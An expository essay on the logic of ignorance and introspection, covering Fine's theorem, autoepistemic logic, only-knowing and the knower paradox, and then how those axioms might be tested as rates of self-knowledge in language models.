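World u is the good case, in which Ramona has checked an empty building and knows that it is empty. In world w, the bad case, she is wrong, and nothing she knows rules out the good case. If we make w accessible from u as well, the relation becomes symmetric and the model satisfies S5. Ip is then true in both worlds, so Ramona knows that she is ignorant and IIp is false.

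In Stalnaker's system, an agent that believes neither p nor ¬p knows that it is ignorant, so an agent is second-order ignorant exactly when it holds a mistaken or lucky conviction. Aldini and colleagues reach a similar result with weaker assumptions about belief. Someone who believes p without knowing it is second-order ignorant if she takes herself to know whatever she believes, because she mistakes her belief for knowledge. If she instead knows that she believes p and knows that she does not know it, she is ignorant only at the first order, even if her belief is false.

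### How the result depends on the system

In S4, there are three possibilities for any p. The agent may not be ignorant at all, in which case step 1 rules out every higher order. It may be ignorant and know it, which makes IIp false. Or it may be ignorant without knowing it, and then it is ignorant at every order. Fine compares this with other systems:

| System | Difference from S4 | Possible patterns of ignorance |
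|---|---|---|
| S4 | None | No ignorance; known ignorance; ignorance at every order |
| S5 | Adds axiom 5 | No ignorance; known ignorance |
| S4M | Adds MKp ∨ MK¬p | No ignorance; ignorance at every order |
| T | Drops axiom 4 | Any combination of orders |

S4M excludes known ignorance because an agent that knew Ip would know that it knows neither p nor ¬p. Neither MKp nor MK¬p could then be true, but the extra axiom requires one of them to be. If we read MKp as belief, as Stalnaker does, the axiom describes someone who has a conviction on every question, so she can be ignorant of many things without ever knowing that she is.

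In the system T, which keeps only axioms K and T, the orders of ignorance are independent. An agent could be ignorant at every prime-numbered order and at no other. It could also know of its ignorance at any given order, know that it knows, and so on indefinitely.

Williamson's dial shows how this can happen. With the hand at 4:00, the observer knows p, "the hand is between 3:55 and 4:05", so she is not ignorant whether p. But for all she knows the hand is at 4:01, where she would be ignorant whether p because she could not rule out 4:06. So IIp is true and Ip is false, which is impossible in S4 by step 1. She also knows that IIp is true, because at each of the eleven whole-minute positions open to her, she could not rule out 4:00, where she knows p, and also could not rule out some position where she does not.

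Fan criticises Fine's reliance on S4 and shows that the black hole disappears in neighbourhood semantics. This semantics gives each world a list of sets of worlds, and the agent knows p at a world if the set of worlds where p is true is on that world's list. In Fan's three-world example, the agent knows IIp at every world. But the lists correspond to an ordinary accessibility relation that is reflexive and not transitive, so the black hole disappears because axiom 4 is given up, as with the dial.

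Fine observes that the impossibility still holds if the weaker axiom D replaces axiom T, so the result also covers belief. Say that an agent suspends belief on p, written Sp, when it believes neither p nor ¬p. Suppose that it believes SSp. Step 1 does not use axiom T, so SSp still implies Sp, and the agent believes Sp. By axiom 4 for belief, it believes that it believes Sp. But SSp also implies that it does not believe Sp, so it also believes that it does not believe Sp, and its beliefs are inconsistent. In KD45, negative introspection prevents SSp from being true, so the result matters only for agents that can be wrong or uncertain about what they believe.

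### What an honest speaker can say

Suppose that an honest speaker says only what she knows. She can often say "I don't know whether p". Fine, for example, knows that he doesn't know whether it is raining in London, because he knows that he lacks the evidence to settle the question. But "I don't know whether I know whether p" expresses IIp, which no one can know in S4, so an honest speaker never says it. If IIp is true of her, then "I don't know whether p" is also true, but she doesn't know that either, so she can only stay silent about whether she knows.

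Someone else can know that Ramona is second-order ignorant, because the theorem concerns only what she can know about herself. If a speaker says "I don't know whether I know", and this is true, a listener can conclude from step 1 that the speaker does not know the answer.

People do say that they don't know whether they know something, and they often seem to be right. One explanation is that axiom 4 is false, in which case the observer of the dial can honestly say that she does not know whether she knows p. Another is that the speaker is talking about explicit knowledge and has not yet searched her memory. Fine's theorem is about implicit knowledge, so this second use of the sentence does not contradict it.

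### Rival definitions of ignorance

The theorem is about ignorance whether p, but some philosophers and logicians understand ignorance differently. The standard view, as Kubyshkina and Petrolo call it, equates being ignorant of a statement with not knowing it. Oddly, this makes someone who knows that 1 + 1 is not 3 ignorant of 1 + 1 = 3. The formula Ip avoids that result because it is false of anyone who knows the negation of p.

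Critics of the standard view often conclude that people can be ignorant only of truths. If there is no dog in the yard and Zoe doesn't know this, she is ignorant of the fact that there is no dog, but she can't be ignorant that there is a dog, because that is false. This favours defining ignorance of p as p ∧ ¬Kp, meaning that p is true but she does not know it. Ignorance would then no longer be simply the opposite of knowledge, and ignorance of p would no longer imply ignorance of ¬p, since p and ¬p cannot both be true. The definition would also make ignorance useless for self-reports, because by Fitch's theorem nobody can know that a particular statement is a truth she does not know. Anyone ignorant of a truth would therefore also be ignorant of her own ignorance.

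Another definition counts an agent as ignorant only when the agent is wrong. Fan (2024), in *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance*, studies "radical ignorance", which other logicians proposed to capture the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at something to overrate their ability. An agent is radically ignorant about p when it believes p and p is false, or believes ¬p and p is true. The original definition also required Ip, but Fan notes that this is redundant because false belief already implies Ip under the usual assumptions. Ramona meets this definition, unlike Zoe, who has no view about the dog. This difference shows a weakness in the standard view, which treats both women as ignorant in the same way although only Zoe can report her ignorance. But a definition under which Zoe is not ignorant at all is far from ordinary usage.

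Other logicians start from people who do not grasp the question. Bonzio and colleagues give the example of the physicist Max Planck, who knew that the theory of radiation from hot bodies failed at high frequencies. According to them, he had no idea what kind of thing the explanation could be, so he was not wondering whether a particular explanation was true. They call this severe ignorance and represent it with a third truth value, which a compound statement takes whenever any part of it does. An agent is severely ignorant of p when p has this third value in every accessible world. Ignorance of two statements then does imply ignorance of their conjunction, but IIp no longer implies Ip, so step 1 of Fine's proof fails.

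Bonzio and colleagues' other examples are less convincing. They write that in November 2021 everyone was severely ignorant of whether the new Omicron variant of the coronavirus was "a variant of concern", but epidemiologists understood that question and lacked only the data to answer it. They also describe a student who is ignorant of every topic in a logic course, and argue that she must be ignorant of their conjunction. Fine's notion of complete ignorance about a subject describes her case without a third truth value, because it requires only that she be ignorant of each topic.

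Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt a better case from Stalnaker. Let p be "England can avoid a war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". William III of England knew whether p was true, but he had no concept of nuclear war. The statement p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q) is logically equivalent to p, yet it seems wrong to say that William knew whether it was true. If so, an agent can know whether one statement is true and be ignorant of an equivalent one. Defenders of the standard view would have to give up the rule that treats equivalent statements alike, and with it the idea that the accessible worlds alone determine what an agent knows.

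Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore assign each statement a topic and each agent a set of topics that it grasps. The agent is ignorant whether p if it does not grasp the topic of p, or if p is true at one accessible world and false at another. In their system, Ip has the same topic as p, so an agent that does not grasp that topic is also ignorant whether Ip, whether IIp, and so on at every order, with or without axiom 4. William could still have known that he did not understand the words "nuclear war", but that would be knowledge about the words rather than about nuclear war.

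## Working out what one does not know from what one does know

Axioms determine which reports of ignorance an agent could truthfully make, but they do not tell it how to arrive at one. An agent whose knowledge is a list of sentences can try to derive p from the list, then ¬p. If neither follows, it does not know whether p.

Researchers in logic-based AI call a system's list of sentences about its world a knowledge base. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) describes a robot whose knowledge base contains sentences about the toy blocks around it, such as "the black block is on the floor". The robot plans its moves by deriving consequences from these sentences. It may also need to recognise what it does not know. One of Bolander's examples of an introspective belief is "I have no knowledge about a striped block". The knowledge base does not have to state this, because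 the robot can work it out from the sentences that are there.

### Deriving ignorance from a stock of sentences

Suppose a program that diagnoses faults in a heating system stores only one sentence, p ∨ q. Here p is "the pump is faulty", q is "the valve is faulty", and ∨ means "or" and allows both.

There are four combinations of working and faulty parts, and the stock rules out only the one in which both work. p is true in two of the remaining three and false in the other. So neither p nor ¬p follows from the stock, which gives Mp and M¬p, and therefore Ip. The same reasoning gives Iq. The program can report that the pump or the valve is faulty and that it does not know which. To know something here means to have a stock from which it follows, so the program counts as logically omniscient, a harmless assumption when there are only two parts.

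Now an engineer inspects the pump and adds p to the stock. Two combinations remain, and p is true in both. The program now knows p and has to withdraw "I don't know whether the pump is faulty". It still does not know whether q is true.

This withdrawal could not happen in ordinary logic, which is monotonic. Adding a premise never removes a conclusion, because every derivation from the old premises remains valid. Reasoning that allows such withdrawals is called nonmonotonic.

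A more drastic rule, the closed-world assumption, treats whatever does not follow from the stock as false. It suits a railway timetable, where a train that is not listed does not run. It is also nonmonotonic. Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out that it yields ¬q from a stock containing only p, but not once q is added. The rule would fail for the heating program, whose only premise is p ∨ q. Neither p nor q follows from that premise, so the program would conclude that both parts work, which contradicts the premise.

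### Autoepistemic logic

McDermott and Doyle's *Non-Monotonic Logic I* (1980) formalized this kind of reasoning. It added an operator M, read "it is consistent that", and a rule that makes Mp derivable whenever ¬p is not derivable.

The rule is circular. Whether ¬p is derivable depends on everything else that is derivable, including conclusions from the rule itself, so a later conclusion can undermine an earlier use of the rule. McDermott and Doyle therefore could not define the theorems by building them up in stages. They instead used fixed points, where one proposes a complete set of conclusions, applies the rules to it, and checks that the result is the same set.

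Their fixed points were too weak. Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, attribute this to the definition, which adds statements about what the agent does not believe but none about what it does. The heating program would conclude that it does not believe p, but it would not conclude that it believes p ∨ q. The logic even permits a consistent theory that contains both ¬p and Mp, so that p is false and yet consistent with everything in the theory.

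Robert Moore's replacement, autoepistemic logic, supplies the missing half. Let A be the agent's premises and T a proposed set of all its beliefs. T is a stable expansion of A when

T = the logical consequences of A ∪ {Bs : s ∈ T} ∪ {¬Bs : s ∉ T}.

The symbol ∪ combines sets, and s ∈ T means that the sentence s is in T. The definition requires the agent to believe its premises, to be right about what it does and does not believe, and to draw every consequence. It also forbids any belief without support from these sources. T occurs on both sides, so this is again a fixed point, and one tests a proposal by checking it. With p ∨ q as the only premise:

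1. Propose a T that contains neither p nor q. The right-hand side then includes ¬Bp and ¬Bq.
2. Neither p nor q follows from p ∨ q together with statements about what the program believes. The proposal passes.
3. Propose instead a T that contains p. The right-hand side now includes Bp, but p does not follow from p ∨ q and Bp. The proposal fails, and so does any other that goes beyond the consequences of p ∨ q about the pump and the valve.

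There is therefore exactly one stable expansion, and it contains ¬Bp and ¬B¬p. If the engineer adds p to the premises, the new expansion contains Bp instead of ¬Bp.

The program made no mistake in concluding ¬Bp. Moore and colleagues compare such statements to "I am hungry", which can be true at one time and false at another. "I don't believe that the pump is faulty" was true before the inspection and false after it. By contrast, someone who assumes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin was wrong from the start. Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, also distinguishes reasoning about what is normally the case from reasoning about what must be true if a certain fact is not known. The distinction is less clear between the formal systems. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*,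 argue that Raymond Reiter's logic of defaults actually formalizes the second kind of reasoning.

An agent can also use its ignorance as evidence about the world. Moore believes he has no older brother, although nobody told him so, because he would know about one if he had one. Suppose a sensor on the valve is meant to detect every fault, so the heating program has the further premise q → Bq. It does not believe q, so it concludes ¬q, and from p ∨ q it then concludes p, that the fault is in the pump, without an inspection. If an engineer later finds the valve is faulty and adds q, the program has to withdraw both conclusions. This time ¬q was false all along, because the premise about the sensor was false.

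Some sets of premises have several stable expansions, and some have none. The pair ¬Bp → q and ¬Bq → p has two, because an agent that does not believe p has to believe q, and vice versa. An observer who knows only these premises can conclude that the agent believes one of p and q, but not which. The premise ¬Bp → p has no stable expansion, because not believing p would give the agent a reason to believe it, and once it believed p, that reason would be gone.

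The premise Bp → p, "if I believe p, then p is true", has two expansions, and in one of them the agent believes p only because it believes p. McDermott ran into this problem in 1982 when he tried to strengthen the original logic with the axioms of S5, which include such a premise for every statement. Moore and colleagues point out that an agent that assumes it is infallible is liable to believe anything. With the S5 axioms, any statement could support itself, so every statement appeared in some fixed point, and "I don't believe p" was never a theorem.

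They also explain why the operator has to stand for belief. As in Stalnaker's system, an agent can discover by introspection that p is missing from its stock, but not that a sentence in the stock is false. The calculation gives correct reports about knowledge only if every sentence in the stock is true.

### Knowing only that p or q

"I know that p or q" does not imply "I don't know p", since anyone who knows p also knows that p or q. Ignorance of p follows only if "p or q" is all that the program knows. The lecture slides *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing* give a similar example. If all I know is that George's father is a teacher, then I know that someone is a teacher but not who. If "all I know" is changed to "I know", it no longer follows that I don't know who is a teacher.

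In 1985, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proposed a definition of what it means for a formula to be "all" an agent knows. The more worlds are open to an agent, the less it knows, so an agent that knows only a given thing should have as many worlds open to it as that knowledge allows. Engelfriet and Venema, in *A modal logic of information change*, state the definition using maximal sets of worlds. A set is maximal for a formula if the formula is true of an agent with those worlds open to it, and would be false if the set were any larger. Halpern and Moses call a formula honest if it has exactly one maximal set.

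K(p ∨ q) is honest. Its maximal set consists of the three worlds in which at least one part is faulty, and in that state the program knows neither p nor q. Kp is honest too, with a maximal set of two worlds. But the formula Kp ∨ Kq, "I know p or I know q", has two maximal sets:

- the worlds in which the pump is faulty, where the program knows p and is ignorant whether q;
- the worlds in which the valve is faulty, where it knows q and is ignorant whether p.

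Combining the two states leaves all three worlds open, so the program knows neither p nor q, and Kp ∨ Kq is false. The formula therefore does not describe a unique state of minimal knowledge. *Monotonicity and Persistence in Preferential Logics* notes that one can still infer that the agent does not know both p and q, since this is true in either state.

An engineer might truthfully tell a colleague that the program knows p or knows q, having forgotten which. But Kp ∨ Kq could not be all that the program knows. If it knows p, then by positive introspection it also knows that it knows p, which is more than the formula states. Engelfriet and Venema prove more generally that a formula is honest exactly when knowing only that formula amounts to knowing only some sentence without K. For K(p ∨ q) that sentence is p ∨ q, but for Kp ∨ Kq there isn't one.

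Autoepistemic logic is stricter still, since there is no stable expansion if Bp ∨ Bq is the only premise. Suppose T were such an expansion. If T contained neither p nor q, it would contain ¬Bp and ¬Bq, which together contradict the premise. If T contained p or q, nothing would justify including it.

Halpern and Moses defined minimal knowledge in S5, a logic of knowledge. *Reasoning About Only Knowing with Many Agents* reports that, for a single agent, their notion stays the same in KD45, the logic of belief. The definition therefore does not require the agent's starting beliefs to be true, although the result can be read as knowledge only if they are.

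In *All I Know*, Levesque added an operator O to the language, meaning "all I know is that". As Halpern and Lakemeyer (2018) restate the semantics in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, Oα is true when Kα is true and every world where α is true is accessible. Levesque expresses the second condition with an operator N, where Nα means that α is true in every world that is *not* accessible. Oα is then short for Kα ∧ N¬α.

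The key axiom is Nα → ¬Kα, for any α that contains no operators such as K and is not a logical truth. If α were true in all the accessible worlds and in all the others, it would be true in every world, and so would be a logical truth. The program's ignorance now has an ordinary proof:

1. O(p ∨ q) implies N(¬p ∧ ¬q). In every inaccessible world, both parts work.
2. It therefore implies N(p ∨ ¬q), since p ∨ ¬q follows from ¬q.
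3. p ∨ ¬q is not a logical truth, because it is false when only the valve is faulty. By the axiom, the program does not know it: ¬K(p ∨ ¬q).
4. If the program knew p, it would know p ∨ ¬q. So ¬Kp.

The same proof with p and q exchanged gives ¬Kq. No theorem of this logic has to be withdrawn when the program learns something new. If it learns p, O(p ∨ q) becomes false and Op becomes true, so the proof is still valid but its premise is no longer true. Halpern and Lakemeyer describe the nonmonotonicity as "hidden within" the O operator.

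### When the search does not end

For a stock of statements like the heating program's, the calculation always finishes, because n basic statements give a finite number of combinations to check. That number is 2ⁿ, so checking them all can take a very long time. McDermott and Doyle proved that their logic without quantifiers is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

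A stock that contains sentences about all objects and the relations between them requires first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth. The same limit applies to what follows from any consistent stock that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

A program can still list everything that follows, by generating all possible proofs one after another. If it could also list everything that does not follow, it could decide whether any given sentence follows by running the two lists side by side and waiting for the sentence to appear on one of them. No algorithm can do that, so no program can list everything that does not follow.

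Ignorance is harder to confirm than knowledge. If p follows from the stock, a long enough search will find a proof. If neither p nor ¬p follows, the search may go on forever, and failing to find a proof so far never shows that none exists. Levesque's method has the same problem, because his key axiom applies only to statements that are not logical truths. Halpern and Lakemeyer note that this is a problem in the first-order case, and that his first-order proof system turned out to be incomplete.

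An engineer can make the search finite by stopping it after a fixed number of steps. "I don't know" then means "I did not find a proof in n steps", which the program can always check. But the program may then fail to report knowing something that follows from what it knows. Moore and colleagues observe that p might take exactly n steps to derive and p ∨ q one more. If p is "the pump is faulty" and q is "the valve is faulty", the program would report that it knows the pump is faulty but does not know that at least one of the two is faulty.

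### A theory cannot prove that it fails to prove something

A different limit appears if we identify an agent's knowledge with what a single theory can prove, including what it can prove about its own proofs. Write □p for "the theory proves p" and ⊥ for a contradiction. A theory with enough arithmetic can code its sentences and proofs as numbers, so □p is itself a sentence of the theory. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to such a theory under these conditions:

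- If the theory proves p, it proves □p.
- It proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- It proves □p → □□p.

They correspond to necessitation, axiom K and axiom 4. Together they imply that the theory proves the following, for any sentence p:

1. ⊥ → p. Anything follows from a contradiction.
2. □⊥ → □p, by applying the first two conditions to line 1.
3. ¬□p → ¬□⊥, by reversing line 2. If even one sentence is unprovable, the theory is consistent.
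4. □¬□p → □¬□⊥, by applying the first two conditions to line 3.
5. □¬□⊥ → □⊥. This is Gödel's second theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
6. □¬□p → □⊥, from lines 4 and 5.

Line 5 depends on a sentence G that is provably equivalent to ¬□G. Suppose □G. By the third condition, □□G. Since the theory proves G → ¬□G, we have □¬□G, and □□G and □¬□G together give □⊥. So □G → □⊥, and therefore ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥ → G. The theory proves this last implication, so the first two conditions give □¬□⊥ → □G. Combining this with □G → □⊥ gives line 5.

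By line 6, if the theory proves that a given sentence is unprovable, then the theory is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove even that "0 = 1" is unprovable. If knowledge is provability in such a theory, positive introspection holds, but negative introspection fails for every sentence that the agent does not know. This failure is much worse than in S4, where agents can often know that they are ignorant.

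The result does not apply to the heating program because the proof of its ignorance uses reasoning from outside its own stock. Checking the four combinations of truth values for p and q shows that p does not follow from p ∨ q. Similarly, for richer theories, a stronger theory can sometimes prove that a weaker one does not prove p, but the stronger theory still cannot prove this kind of claim about itself.

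### The knower paradox

Self-reference causes a more direct problem if knowledge is a predicate of sentences. In the modal logics, K is an operator placed in front of a formula, like "not". A program that stores sentences as data might instead have a predicate, "the program knows x", where x can be the name of any sentence in its language, including one that contains the predicate. If the language has enough arithmetic, or some other way to name sentences, one can construct a sentence D equivalent to "the program does not know D".

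1. Suppose that the program knows D. Whatever it knows is true, so D is true, and the program does not know D. This is a contradiction.
2. So the program does not know D.
3. Line 2 is equivalent to D, so this argument has proved D.
4. The program can follow the proof, and it knows whatever it has proved. So it knows D, which contradicts line 2.

The medieval logician Thomas Bradwardine gave a version of this argument. David Kaplan and Richard Montague rediscovered it in 1960 and named it the knower paradox. Its two assumptions, that whatever is known is true and that whatever is proved is known, seem hard to deny. Gödel's sentence G has the same form as D but leads to no contradiction. Line 1 depends on the principle □p → p, which a consistent theory of this kind does not prove for every p.

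The simplest solution is to keep K as an operator. Formulas then cannot refer to themselves, so D does not exist. Moore and colleagues point out that autoepistemic logic contains no self-referential formulas for this reason. But the basic modal language also cannot express general claims about sentences, such as "some of my beliefs are false". This is another of Bolander's examples, and a sensible thing for a fallible agent to believe.

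Another solution, modelled on Alfred Tarski's treatment of truth, divides knowledge into levels. The lowest knowledge predicate applies only to sentences about the world, the next also applies to sentences that contain the lowest, and so on. No predicate applies to sentences that contain that same predicate, which excludes D. Other logicians keep a single predicate and restrict the principles about knowledge, for example by denying that everything proved is known. A few change the underlying logic instead. Bolander keeps ordinary first-order logic and uses a graph of the dependencies between sentences to prove that several theories of introspection are consistent.

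The paradox is a danger for a system that has to reason without restriction about everything it knows, including its own reports, but it does not affect a program that reports only on pumps and valves.

### What the calculation needs

To derive "I don't know whether p", a system needs a well-defined set of sentences that it knows. It also needs a consequence relation, which determines what follows from that set. This may be full logical consequence or only what a particular program can derive in n steps. The same set can yield different reports depending on which relation the system uses.

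The remaining requirement is a guarantee that the stock contains everything the system knows, though not every truth about the heating system. Suppose the engineer recorded p in a second file, which the program uses to order spare parts but the calculation leaves out. The program would report that it did not know whether the pump was faulty and then order a new pump. The premise p ∨ q cannot provide the guarantee, because it does not imply that there are no other premises. The guarantee has to come from how the system is built. This is possible for a database but not for a language model, whose parameters are not a list of sentences.

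## Turning the logical axioms into tests for a language model

Testing whether a language model satisfies an axiom such as ¬Kp → K¬Kp first requires deciding what K means in a system with no list of known sentences.

### Three candidates for knowledge

A model is usually said to know a fact if it answers a question about it correctly, but the answer can be a lucky guess, and it may change when someone rewords the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It tests each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with four questions, made up of a question and its reverse, each worded two ways. For example, one question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and its reverse asks where Oasis played their first gig. The model answers each question eight times. It *knows* the fact if more than half of its answers are right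 on each of the four questions. It *encodes* the fact if more than half are right on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact.

The two conditions can give very different results. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. If such a model outputs "I don't know who first played at the Boardwalk", it may still encode the answer, so the report may be true only of what it knows. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) has a category for facts that a model has in its parameters but gets right only with some forms of the prompt. These facts resemble the implicit knowledge of the arithmetician who has not yet worked out that 8,051 is not prime.

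Another candidate is information that researchers can decode from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually use a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs correct answers to a question with incorrect ones and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based on the models' output probabilities. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

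It would be odd to say that a model knows something it almost never outputs. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes between information that a system contains, information that affects which conclusions it keeps, and information it can use to judge its own conclusions. A successful probe shows only that the system contains the information.

The remaining option is to count a system as knowing whatever it says it knows. Every claim to knowledge would then be true by definition, and DeepSeek-V3 would have known three different birthdays for the same man. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, consider the similar view that a model knows whatever it outputs, and object that it removes the difference between asserting something and knowing it. It is more useful to treat what a system says about its knowledge as the report to be checked.

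Fierro and colleagues also translate stricter philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests. Under one of them, a model knows a statement only if it believes everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. When they asked a small Llama 3 model about platypuses, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. By this definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. Many people would fail this test too, and under a looser definition that tolerates occasional exceptions, the model does know it. In the researchers' survey of about 100 specialists, 54% of the philosophers said that current language models do not know things and 11% said that they do. Computer scientists divided almost evenly, 31% to 34%.

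### When a model has a belief

Correct answers alone cannot separate false belief from having no view. That requires some way to tell what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions that the model should be able to answer.
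- **Coherence:** they are logically consistent, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model's output depends on the representation as it would on a belief.

None of these is enough alone. Some early probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. A set of statements can easily be coherent without being true, because the statements true in any one possible world are consistent with one another. There is also some evidence against uniformity, since the pattern that marks truth seems to differ between positive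 and negative statements about cities.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers alter the representation and see whether the model does worse. For example, if they shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. This test is limited because nobody can fully explain how a model produces its output, and because true beliefs would help a deceptive system as much as an honest one.

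The accuracy condition is poorly suited to studying ignorance, because the beliefs that matter most there are false. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest validating a method on settled facts first and then using it to look for errors. This works only if the method carries over to new subjects, so it depends on the uniformity condition, which has the weakest evidence.

A more basic objection, which Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, is that belief may not require an internal representation of truth. On dispositionalist theories, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes and Stalnaker has defended, believing p means being disposed to act and think in suitable ways. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) looked for such dispositions by having language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software that differed on four attributes. A simple statistical model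 of each system's past choices predicted its new ones 80% of the time. The attribute that the system named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice only 61% of the time, so a system can behave as if it had stable priorities and still describe them badly.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the behaviour of language models provides too little evidence. A person who prefers a bet on p to a bet on q reveals that she thinks p more likely, but a model has no use for the winnings. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that when a model asserts something and later contradicts it, it is not obvious which assertion is its real belief unless the model also acts. This reply is weaker for agents that run code or use websites, since they may act on one of the two assertions.

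### From axioms to rates

The simplest test counts a correct answer as knowledge and compares it with what the system says about itself. Suppose a tester asks a system 1,000 questions. In one conversation it has to answer, and in another it only says whether it knows the answer. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, separate the questions in this way so that the model cannot base its report on an answer it has already given. The results are:

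| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I know" | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| Says "I don't know" | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Each of the three axioms then becomes a rate:

- **Axiom T** (what the agent knows is true): of the 700 claims to know, 540 go with a right answer, or 77%.
- **Axiom 4** (it knows what it knows): of the 600 questions it answers correctly, it says "I know" on 540, or 90%.
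- **Axiom 5** (it knows what it does not know): of the 400 questions it gets wrong, it says "I don't know" on 240, or 60%. This is its negative-introspection rate.

The same 160 confident errors lower the rates for both axiom T and axiom 5. They make up 23% of the system's claims to know and 40% of the questions it gets wrong. The two axioms can fail on different answers only if the system may also say nothing about whether it knows, because silence about a wrong answer violates axiom 5 but not T.

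The rate for T also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose the system keeps its rates of 90% and 60% on an easier test, where it answers 900 questions correctly. It will make 810 true claims to know and 40 false ones, so the rate for T rises to 95%. On a harder test with only 200 correct answers, the rate falls to 36%, although the system is just as good at recognizing what it knows.

Park and colleagues ran their version on trivia questions with three models that newer releases have since replaced. Their published figures imply these rates:

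| Model | Axiom T | Axiom 4 | Axiom 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 88% | 95% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 47% |

Gemini was right 93% of the time when it claimed to know the answer, but it was also right 93% of the time overall, so its claims gave a user almost no information. It recognized only about one in eight of the questions it got wrong. Neither rate means much without the other, because a system that always says "I know" would score 100% on axiom 4 and zero on axiom 5.

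A stricter definition of knowledge changes all three numbers. Suppose the system fails to repeat 100 of the 600 correct answers in the first example when the questions are reworded, and that it had said "I know" on 80 of those. It now knows 500 answers and says "I know" on 460 of them, so the score for axiom 4 rises to 92%. The score for axiom 5 falls to 52%, because the system says "I don't know" on only 260 of the 500 questions whose answers it does not know. Only 460 of its 700 claims to know are true, or 66%, although 540 of them came with a correct answer to the original question.

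### What one counterexample shows

An axiom applies to every statement and every state the agent could be in, so one exception refutes it. The system in the example violates axiom 5 on 160 questions and axiom 4 on 60, so neither axiom holds for it.

Passing a test cannot prove that a system satisfies an axiom. If a system made no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical estimate. Users may also ask about subjects that the test left out. The axioms also apply to statements about knowledge, to statements about those statements, and so on without end. Establishing an axiom would require a proof based on how the system works, which is possible for the program that diagnoses faults in a heating system.

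Even a counterexample needs interpretation, because a grader may mark a right answer wrong or a probe may misread the model's state. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a violation means the model's beliefs are incoherent, the measurement fails to reflect them, or both. They check the measurement separately by rewording questions and answers, which should leave the measured confidence unchanged. If the measurement passes and the violation remains, incoherent beliefs become the more likely cause. The check is not conclusive, since a faulty method that always returned the same number would also pass.

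### Belief as high probability

A report such as "I am 70% sure" is neither a claim to know nor an admission of ignorance. One way to connect such reports with the logic is to choose a threshold c of at least one half. A system believes p if its probability for p is above c, and disbelieves p if its probability for ¬p is above c. It has no view on p in the band between, where 1 − c ≤ P(p) ≤ c. This band doesn't capture ignorance that comes from false belief, since a system may give a false statement a probability of 0.99.

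van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, study the logic of this kind of belief. It satisfies D, 4 and 5 in their models. The agent also believes whatever follows from any single belief, because a consequence is at least as probable as its premise. But it need not believe what follows from several beliefs together, so axiom K fails.

A lottery shows why. Suppose exactly one of 100 tickets wins and the threshold is 0.95. The system believes of each ticket that it will lose, since the probability is 0.99. It also believes that the first four tickets will all lose, since the probability is 0.96. It has no view on whether the first five will all lose, because that probability is 0.95, which is not above the threshold. It disbelieves that all 100 will lose, which is impossible, even though it believes of each individual ticket that it will lose.

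With a higher threshold, the same problem arises in a larger lottery. Closure holds again if knowledge means a probability of exactly 1, and van Eijck and Renne report that this notion satisfies all of S5. But a language model normally gives every possible continuation a nonzero probability. If those numbers are its degrees of belief, it would never be certain of anything and so, by this definition, would know nothing.

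The lottery does not show that the system has reasoned badly, so a test of its consistency should check the probabilities, which do have to obey exact laws. For example, a conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposes a stricter alternative, in which a belief's probability must stay above the threshold when the agent supposes any statement it does not disbelieve. "One of tickets 1 to 5 will win" has a probability of 0.05, so the system neither believes nor disbelieves it. If the system supposes that it is true, the probability that ticket 1 will lose falls to 0.8. This is below the threshold, so the system does not believe, in Leitgeb's sense, that ticket 1 will lose.

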